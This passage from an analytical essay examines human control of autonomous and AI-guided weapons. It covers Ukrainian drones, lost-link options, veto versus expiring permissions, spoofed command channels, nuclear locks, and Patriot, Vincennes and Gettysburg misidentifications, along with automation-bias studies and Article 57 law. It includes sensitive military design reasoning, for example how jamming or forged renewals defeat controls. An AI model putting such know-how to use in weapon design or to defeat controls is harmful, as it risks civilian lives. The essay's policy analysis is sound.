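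Ukraine's total drone production kept rising. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* puts it at about 5 million for 2025 and reports a plan for at least 8 million in 2026. Its 2024 figure of 1.5 million is lower than CSIS's, so all these totals are rough.

The newsletter Trench Art describes how AI guidance spread to longer-range drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports how, according to the defence ministry, long-range drones find their way without satellite navigation. They compare roads and rivers in the camera image with stored satellite pictures, then switch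 to autonomous control for the final approach.

It is less clear how often the software also chooses the target. The Norwegian trade-press article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots still fly the drones manually to the target. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) also describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. According to Pavlov and Hunder, Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike. But Janes describes the Hornet's tracking system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and a drone with those capabilities could also attack a target that no person has seen.

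### Five things a weapon can do without a link

| Behaviour | Military cost | Humanitarian cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission fails, and the enemy may follow the weapon to its crew | An armed aircraft flies home unsupervised over whatever lies on the route |
| Circle and wait | The weapon burns fuel and makes an easy target | Small if it cannot attack meanwhile, but it has to come down somewhere |
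| Land | The enemy may pick up a nearly intact weapon | Civilians may find live explosives |
| Self-destruct | A brief interruption can cost the whole weapon | Blast and debris may hit people below |
| Continue | The lowest, because cutting the link achieves little | The highest, because nobody can call off a mistaken attack |

Civilian drones that lose contact usually hover, return home or land, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a set of training notes for pilots. *Link Loss (LTE)*, from the civil drone manual Lamprecht, warns that an automatic return may cause significant damage to people, property or critical infrastructure because no pilot is in control. Many loitering munitions, like the Switchblade, can't return because their makers don't intend them to survive the mission, as the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains.

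Designers can combine the options. A weapon might climb to get clear of a hill, circle for five minutes while it tries to reconnect, and then fly to a patch of empty ground that its crew picked before launch. A sequence like this is useful because the weapon usually can't tell why the link has gone. The enemy or its own side may be jamming it, or the operator's radio may have a flat battery, and a weapon that destroyed itself as soon as it lost contact would be lost in all of these cases.

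A weapon that "continues" after losing contact may finish an attack on a target that a person has already selected, or it may go on searching and select new targets by itself. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive prohibited the second behaviour in semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or deteriorated, these weapons were not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

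The 2023 version of the directive omits that sentence, although the rule arguably survives in the Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. But the definition describes what designers intend and doesn't specify, as the old sentence did, which failure they must design for. The department could easily restore the sentence when it rewrites the directive.

Another change in 2023 made some weapons more dependent on their links. The old text let supervised base defences skip the senior review only if people were with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. Scharre points out that the new text drops this condition. A gun some distance from the base it protects can now qualify, and if its link fails there may be nobody near enough to switch it off.

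### Veto or expiring permission

Under a veto design, the weapon may attack until somebody tells it to stop. Under an expiring permission, it may attack only for a set time after the last renewal, and then it must stop by itself. The two behave almost identically when the link is perfect. If the link fails, the veto weapon may carry on because no order to stop can reach it, while the other must stop once its permission expires.

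The table uses an invented weapon that searches for its own targets, has six hours of endurance, and has a permission that lasts 60 seconds. It also uses an invented error rate, in which the weapon comes across something it would wrongly attack once in every ten hours of searching, on average. The table ignores the chance that the weapon finds a real target first.

| When the link fails | Veto: time it stays dangerous | Veto: chance of a wrong attack | Expiring permission: time it stays dangerous | Expiring permission: chance of a wrong attack |
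|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 6 hours | 45% | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 0.2% |
| After 1 hour | 5 hours | 39% | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 0.2% |
| After 3 hours | 3 hours | 26% | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 0.2% |
| After 5½ hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 0.2% |

If the link fails after one hour and the two sides agree a ceasefire an hour later, the veto weapon can still attack and break the ceasefire at any time in the next four hours, and its owners can do little except warn the other side. The weapon with the expiring permission will have lost the ability to attack 59 minutes before the ceasefire, but it may still be in the air with a warhead, so it also needs somewhere to go.

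The renewals have to be frequent. If the operator's equipment sends one a minute and a fifth of all messages get lost, the weapon will miss about 72 of its 360 renewals in six hours. If the equipment sends one every ten seconds, the permission lapses only when six in a row fail, and the chance of that happening at least once in six hours is about 10 percent. The 10 percent figure assumes that messages fail independently, which they don't under jamming.

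With renewals this frequent, an operator in charge of 20 weapons would have to send two a second, so in practice software would send them. The weapons would then keep receiving permission as long as the control station was switched on and within reach, even if the operator had fallen asleep. A second, less frequent check could deal with this, for instance by requiring the operator to review and confirm each weapon's situation every 15 minutes.

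### The price of an expiring permission

An enemy can disarm the weapon by cutting the link until its permission expires. Ukraine and Russia have spent years trying to make their drones keep working when the link is cut, so an army that adopted expiring permissions everywhere would lose much of the protection it had gained.

How much jamming the weapon can fly through depends on how long its permission lasts. In 60 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1,200 metres, enough to cross one of the small jamming zones around a Russian vehicle before a 60-second permission expires. Long-range drones have to cross a strip of jamming along the border that is about 60 km wide, according to CSIS, which takes 20 minutes at 50 metres per second. A permission long enough for that crossing would also leave the weapon dangerous for up to 20 minutes after any other loss of contact.

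Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers the objection that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. He replies that leaving a weapon with full authority when its information is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission", but that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose justification has failed. It might no longer be allowed to attack, but it could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or go to a safe area.

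That reply is strong when jamming spoils the weapon's navigation or its picture of the target. It is weaker when only the link has gone, because the camera still works as well as before and stopping the weapon does give the enemy a sanctuary. How long ago a human made the decision seems a better guide to when stopping is worth that disadvantage. Stopping a weapon gains little if a pilot locked it on to a particular tank ten seconds ago, but a great deal if it has been choosing its own targets for three hours since anyone last checked.

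Another article from the Modern War Institute proposes that a person must authorise any action that risks irreversible harm, such as an attack near protected civilian infrastructure. When in doubt, the system would hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort. Without a link, it could only hold or abort.

### Permission that needs no link

A commander can also set an expiry time before launch. Michael Carey argues in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that jamming has made human approval of every attack unworkable as the main safeguard. Carey proposes that commanders instead divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each one, and load the weapon with a map of how much autonomy it may use in each cell and when. When the permitted period ends, the weapon switches to its most restrictive mode. This requires only a clock and a reasonably accurate position estimate,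 both of which can survive jamming, though the estimate gets worse the longer the weapon flies without outside references.

If the six-hour weapon had permission to attack only in one empty field and only for 20 minutes, jamming could not disarm it during that time. But nobody could withdraw the permission either if a convoy of refugees arrived in the fifth minute. The 20-minute limit restricts how long such a mistake can last.

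In *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can or can't do after activation. Deveraux argues that people always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. That argument holds for lost-link behaviour, which people can only choose in advance. It doesn't help with news that arrives after launch, such as a surrender or a ceasefire. Such news is more likely the longer a weapon flies, so Deveraux's position is much easier to accept when flights are short.

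### When the link comes back

Links often fail and return several times in a few minutes. If the weapon regained full permission at the first good signal, it could switch back and forth between being allowed and forbidden to attack, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Oktenli's rule is to remove permission at once and restore it slowly. A thermostat avoids constant switching in a similar way, by turning the heating on and off at slightly different temperatures.

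Restoring permission might require a link that stays steady for some time, agreement between independent sensors, or a new decision by the operator. Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it. If the weapon lost track of a truck it had permission to attack, the permission would not carry over to the next truck. The right delay depends on the weapon. A loitering munition near a village can usually wait a minute, which is too long for a ship's missile defence.

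### Who else might use the channel

An enemy may try to send false commands over a channel that can stop a weapon. A false recall would protect the enemy's forces. A false renewal could keep a weapon dangerous after its owners thought it had stopped, and a false change of target could turn it against its own side or against civilians.

The weapon must therefore check more than whether a message is new and comes from an authorised sender, as it does for an abort. It must also check that this sender may give this particular order, that nobody has altered the message on the way, and that the message concerns this weapon on this mission. If the enemy captures one weapon, the secrets inside it should not work on any other. Even perfect authentication cannot make a message arrive, so the weapon still needs a good lost-link setting.

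The choice between a veto and an expiring permission changes which messages need the most protection. With an expiring permission, an enemy who can jam the link can already disarm the weapon by blocking renewals, so a forged stop order would add little. Protecting renewals and target changes matters far more. With a veto, a forged stop order can stop the weapon when jamming can't. Designers may respond by adding stricter checks on stop orders, which could also cause the weapon to reject a real one.

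An early proposal, *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), called for the weapon to continuously generate and process coded keys for each target until it neutralised the target or aborted the attack. A weapon that could no longer move or had been captured would disarm itself if non-combatants had taken it and destroy itself if hostile forces had. It would therefore have to tell non-combatants from hostile forces, the same problem that makes target profiles of people so unreliable. If it mistook a non-combatant for a hostile fighter, it could destroy itself and kill them.

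The VGI-9 already needs a PIN code before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone without the code can't use its targeting function. American policy also covers interference, although Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 directive had dropped a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told the group that the Defense Department had removed the word "control" for technical accuracy. The deletion probably matters less than it appears to, since the directive still requires anti-tamper protection against interference by unauthorised parties.

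### The comparison with nuclear locks

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of weapons that need permission from elsewhere. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The United States then began fitting permissive action links (PALs), locks inside the weapon that open only with a code. Later versions disable the bomb after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

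Like an expiring permission, a PAL makes the weapon unusable by default. But it controls arming, usually before launch, and can't recall a missile once a crew has unlocked and fired it. It also needs a code only once, for a decision that a president might never make, whereas a loitering munition would need its permission renewed throughout every flight.

A country has at most several thousand nuclear weapons and can afford to guard each one and build an elaborate lock into it. Ukraine makes millions of drones, and many crash where the enemy can collect them. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. A lock that sometimes fails to open is also a much more immediate problem for infantry under attack than for a nuclear force that hopes never to fire.

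Even nuclear forces resisted locks that might stop them from firing. The US Air Force reportedly kept the codes at its missile silos set to eight zeros for years. The US Navy long did without such locks, called permissive action links, on its submarines, partly because it is hard to get a message to a submerged boat. It relied instead on procedures that involved several keys and much of the crew. As with drones, the military was least willing to depend on outside permission where its communications were worst.

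A closer precedent is "Fail Safe", a procedure that the US Strategic Air Command used in the late 1950s. On an alert, its bombers could take off towards their targets, but the crews had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. According to an air force paper in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, this would let the force launch early without committing it to an attack. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that crews also had to cross-check any order to proceed, and compared the procedure with a dead man's throttle, which stops a train if the driver lets go. The National Security Archive describes a related system, "Positive Control", that kept bombers on airborne alert in their orbits unless a "go-code" arrived.

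Under Fail Safe, jamming could have stopped an attack, and the air force accepted that risk because a mistaken nuclear strike would have been much worse. Few commanders would accept the same risk to prevent a mistaken drone strike. The bombers also had crews who could question a strange order. A bomber that turned back could land, refuel and take off again, but most loitering munitions have nowhere to land.

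## Can the people in charge use an override in time?

A weapon that responds to every stop command will still carry out a bad attack if nobody sends the command. In 2003 the crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had the means to stop it from firing, but Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in less than two weeks.

A Patriot battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. The manufacturer, Raytheon, described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

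*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, which the United States built in the early 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, recalls that the army's first guidance in 1984 was to leave the automatic mode off. Crews began to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the army did not act on it.

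### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

The battery had been watching for ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They queried it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, to which friendly aircraft should send a coded radio reply, but received none. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

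The American investigators found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). Much had already gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many models available worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fit them. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power, a fault that might not show up in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

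The British board also criticised the army's training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But people who think a missile is heading for them cannot know that it is safe to wait.

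### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. By then commanders had told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher could not fire until somebody set it to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

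On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when Patriot operators' screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could generate such "ghost tracks" when tracking the same aircraft.

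The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached, its own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found one of the F/A-18s instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

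The official summary seems to describe a more deliberate decision. It states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). By then, one battery had reported a missile, the command centre had classified the track as one, and a second battery had then detected it too. The operators became "increasingly confident" because the reports agreed. But if interference between the radars caused the false track, the reports were not independent, and their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

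### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

Patriot batteries engaged nine real ballistic missiles during the invasion and probably hit all of them. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 18 percent of their eleven engagements. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries wrongly engaged only about one in every 20,000.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It judged that largely automatic operation and training to trust the software were suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. Because of the base-rate effect, an operator who saw a hostile symbol had more reason to doubt it than the training suggested.

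After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls when Patriot batteries may fire, barred them from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Getting that permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

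The longer-term changes were more useful. The army added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

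It is less clear how well the army solved the underlying problem. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the Army Research Laboratory's review blamed the designers for automating functions without enough thought for the work left to people, and the crews for relying on the automation too much. In 2017 Hawley still saw similar mistakes in operational tests when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and the army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Those observations are nearly ten years old, so some of this may have improved.

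### The Vincennes had the right data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. Seven minutes later the ship's crew shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane accurately and showed it climbing, but several crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew had already labelled the plane an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military identification signal, which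 may have come from another aircraft because the equipment kept querying the area around the airport until somebody moved the setting by hand.

The official investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the display, which had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number, without alerting anyone, to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. A crew member who looked up the old number would then have seen data for the descending Navy plane instead of the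 airliner.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error had been decisive, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship from a military airfield during a battle and did not answer warnings. Crowe had a stake in the question, having first told the public that the plane was diving (Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). His argument is still plausible, and if it is right, a better display alone might not have saved the airliner. The Pentagon promised modified displays anyway, along with psychological testing of Aegis operators (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*).

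In the Patriot cases, people accepted the software's wrong classification, and more human involvement might have saved the Tornado. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, and an automatic check of their spoken reports against the recorded altitude could have helped them. Training and policy also matter a great deal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways.

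On 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of the US Navy's own F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen. They shot down the first, whose two aviators ejected safely, and narrowly missed the second. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the navy's inquiry, which found that people had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire. The people on watch did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The investigators still judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the information available.

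### Experiments on trust and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the best-known experiment on it, in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, most students followed the aid.

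The result shows that adding a good machine can make people worse at catching what it misses. But the participants were students at a simulator, and their mistakes had no serious consequences, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained crew would perform under attack.

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little trusted it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers too trusting. However, the experimenters did not assign people their level of knowledge, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

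In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported the most relevant experiment on supervising several weapons at once. In it, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight, each controlling 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and their awareness of the situation became significantly worse. The results also suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

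Better software could probably let one person handle more missiles. The task was also easier in one respect than supervising an autonomous weapon, because the operators had to choose where to send the missiles but did not have to notice when a missile had picked the wrong target.

### One supervisor and 20 attacks

If 20 weapons begin attacks at the same moment and a supervisor needs 15 seconds to judge each attack, judging all of them takes 20 × 15 = 300 seconds, or five minutes. If the supervisor spends only 70 percent of the time judging attacks, it takes just over seven minutes.

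In the earlier time budget, a munition was 40 seconds from impact, and the supervisor had 25 of those seconds to decide. In that time, the supervisor could judge only one of 20 simultaneous attacks. If the weapons need approval, the other 19 attacks don't happen in time, but if the supervisor only has a veto, they go ahead without anyone having judged them. Judging every attack would take 20 supervisors, or one supervisor who spent 1.25 seconds on each.

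Starting earlier helps only up to a point, because targets can change after the supervisor approves them. For the last of the 20 decisions to come in time, a weapon flying at 50 metres per second would have to be nearly 16 km from its target when the process began, which would give the first targets almost five minutes to change after approval. Loitering munitions can avoid this delay by circling until the supervisor gets to them, so that each decision comes just before the attack.

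Attacks spread out over time can also cause trouble, because they sometimes bunch together. The table assumes that attacks start at random times and one supervisor judges them in order, taking 15 seconds for each.

| Attacks per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor looks |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 7.5 seconds |
| 168 | 70% | 17.5 seconds |
| 216 | 90% | 67.5 seconds |

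With 25 seconds for deciding, an attack can wait at most 10 seconds before the supervisor starts considering it. When the supervisor is busy 70 percent of the time, the average wait is already longer than that, although the supervisor appears to have plenty of spare time.

Software could put the most doubtful attacks at the front of the queue. This would help if the software could detect when it was likely to be wrong. But the Tornado had met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so software using the same criteria to sort attacks might well have put it at the back.

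### Do people or machines make fewer mistakes?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that a human should make the decision to kill. In August 2009 Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

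Ramos accepts that an AI system that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but objects to letting the machine decide. In close combat on the ground, a child by the roadside might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks that telling these apart takes a judgement of intentions and context that computers lack.

This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of attacks in a town, where target profiles work badly. The firefight is weaker evidence for it, because a human made the mistake. The Patriot operators near Karbala made theirs for much the same reason, since in both cases several reports agreed but were all wrong. The mistakes involving the Tornado, the F/A-18s and Flight 655 all happened in the sky, although Ramos also suggests that autonomous weapons may work there because it is structured and uncluttered.

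Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Much of the current worry concerns targets recommended by AI, as in the war with Iran.

Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical if experienced operators use them with suitable control measures. Machines don't get tired or fear for their lives. The Vincennes crew misread an altitude under stress, and in Kabul in 2021 people mistakenly attacked an aid worker after watching him for eight hours. More time alone would not have prevented the Kabul mistake.

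These accidents can't settle the dispute. Investigators write reports on failed overrides, but an attack that somebody stopped in time usually leaves nothing to investigate. Nobody knows how many wrong engagements Patriot crews prevented in 2003. We also have no good record of autonomous weapons choosing targets among civilians, so their error rate is mostly a guess from tests. A fair comparison would give people, machines and teams of both the same difficult scenes, and count both wrong attacks and missed targets.

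It would also have to separate careful approvals from rushed ones. In the invented example with 50 square kilometres of traffic, the drones made 4.5 right attacks and 2 wrong ones on average. Suppose a careful reviewer stops 80 percent of the wrong attacks and 10 percent of the right ones. That leaves 4.05 right attacks and 0.4 wrong ones, so the share of wrong attacks falls from 31 to 9 percent. A rushed reviewer who approves 95 percent of attacks regardless of the target leaves 4.3 right and 1.9 wrong, and the share stays at 31 percent.

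Investigators can still blame a rushed reviewer. An army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page Vincennes report and none to RCA, which built Aegis. Blaming the last person in the chain does little to repair a display or a faulty classification rule, though legal liability is a separate question.

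Present evidence supports human approval most strongly for slow attacks among civilians, where the reviewer has information that the weapon lacks, and supports leaving the engagement to the machine most strongly for incoming missiles far from other traffic. Most of the argument is about situations in between, where the quality of supervision probably matters more than whether a person formally approves.

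### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need evidence that doesn't come from the weapon's own software. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which showed them what the software had concluded. A list of friendly aircraft due back that night would have given them a reason to doubt it. Supervisors also need to know which of their own sensors are broken, and the people on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know this.

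The controls have to do what people expect. The tactical director near Karbala had full authority over the launchers and apparently caused the launch by using it. A display reading "automatic: will fire when ready" might have helped more than another layer of approval. After that shootdown, the air force moved the authority to fire further from the crews, which guarded against mistakes but would have been too slow against a ballistic missile. It makes sense, at least for an abort, to let the person who sees the problem act without asking anyone.

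Long, quiet watches make it harder to use an override in time. The general who asked the Army Research Laboratory to review the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for that long, and recommends hands-on training with difficult cases so that crews learn when to trust the system. During exercises, an army could also insert fake targets into routine watches, as airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays. If a crew stopped only 12 of 20 wrong attacks, its commander would know that the veto was unreliable before anyone depended on it.

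Crews will also hesitate to stop attacks if their commanders punish them for stopping one that should have gone ahead. Holding crews accountable can still help. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. A commander could review every attack, whether stopped or completed, by asking whether the decision was reasonable given what the operator could see.

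Waiting is still dangerous when a missile really is coming. Hawley supports a high level of automation against many ballistic missiles at once, because people checking every engagement could be overwhelmed. In that situation, the useful human decision is whether to turn the automatic mode on and when to turn it off. The batteries in Iraq engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, so a slower mode would probably have been safe for long periods, if the crews could count on enough warning to switch back.

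## Does the law of war require that an attack can be called off?

Attackers have a legal duty to stop some attacks they have already begun. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires them to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they are attacking something other than a military objective, or something with special protection, such as a hospital. The same applies if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The aircrew at Shaddadi who redirected a weapon into an empty field when a motorcycle approached did roughly what this rule requires. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists a version of the duty that binds every state.

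Article 57 doesn't specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship in Kunduz, Afghanistan, fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. General John Campbell, then the American commander there, said that the attack began at 2:08 a.m. and that the charity phoned to report it at 2:20. Staff at headquarters didn't realize the mistake until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. The crew could have stopped at any moment, but word of the mistake didn't reach them in time.

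When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel the attack. The gunship's crew could at least have stopped firing, but with some weapons, nobody can cancel the attack after launch.

### Must every weapon be stoppable?

On a strict reading of Article 57, using such a weapon breaches the duty to cancel an attack, because its users give up the means of complying before they know whether they will need it. The wording gives this reading some support, because attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify their targets and take all "feasible" precautions in choosing their weapons, but the clause on cancelling an attack doesn't contain the word. People also can't normally excuse a breach on the grounds that compliance was impossible if they made it impossible themselves.

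The usual reply to the strict reading is that nobody can call back an artillery shell. If the law required that every attack could be called off, armies would breach it with every shell, bullet and unguided bomb, and states don't behave as if they believed that. The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel. If the duty is limited to what is feasible, commanders can meet it beforehand by choosing an area, a period and conditions in which a reason to cancel is unlikely to arise.

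The feasibility reading is the better account of the law as states apply it, but it still limits their freedom to choose weapons that can't be called off. Suppose a unit has both a Harpy, which has no advertised abort function, and a Harop, which has one, and either could destroy the radar it wants to attack. The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon then favours the Harop. Heavy jamming might justify the Harpy, since the Harop's operator would probably lose the link anyway. An army that owns only Harpys has no such choice when it attacks, and Article 57 does not govern what weapons governments buy. That question belongs to the earlier legal review of new weapons.

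The phrase "becomes apparent" also seems to give an advantage to commanders who know less. A commander who launches a weapon with no camera will rarely learn anything that would require an abort. Article 57 limits this advantage by also imposing a duty to verify targets and a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Deliberately avoiding information is hard to reconcile with constant care. But no international court has decided how closely an autonomous weapon must be monitored.

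### Nine hours instead of one minute

The comparison with artillery gets weaker the longer a weapon stays in the air. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that in any hour there is a 2 percent chance that something at the target will make the attack unlawful, such as ambulances parking beside a radar. For a shell with a flight of one minute, the chance is about 0.03 percent, or one in 3,000. For a Harpy that flies for nine hours before it strikes, it is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. A time limit of 20 minutes would reduce it to 0.7 percent.

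The gunner also knows where the shell is going, whereas the Harpy's crew has to consider every place in the region where a radar might start transmitting. Limits set beforehand can still satisfy the duty on a nine-hour mission, but only in a place where very little can change, such as open sea without civilian traffic.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and this affects how long the duty to cancel lasts. If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC argues, the duty lasts for all nine hours. A commander who learns in the third hour that ambulances have arrived must stop the weapon if possible. If the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, the duty to cancel covers just the final dive. But somebody must then take the other precautions for that attack, and the only people who made any decision about it did so hours earlier. A state can't sensibly use the later starting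 point to escape both duties.

A commander who learns of the ambulances but can't stop the weapon still has some options, including a warning. Article 57 separately requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. If the weapon homes in on radar, warning the enemy to keep the radar off would protect everyone beside it. The warning would reveal the attack, but keeping the radar off would achieve part of the attack's purpose.

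A weapon whose permission expires unless renewed comes closer to meeting the duty, because it stops even when jamming would block an abort command. But if software sends the renewals, there may be no one checking whether a reason to cancel the attack has appeared.

### Weapons that must switch themselves off

States have dealt with unstoppable weapons before, by requiring timers and similar devices. Both sides laid sea mines during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some broke loose and sank civilian vessels long afterwards. Hague Convention VIII followed in 1907. It bans anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings, unanchored contact mines that don't become harmless within an hour, and torpedoes that stay dangerous after a miss.

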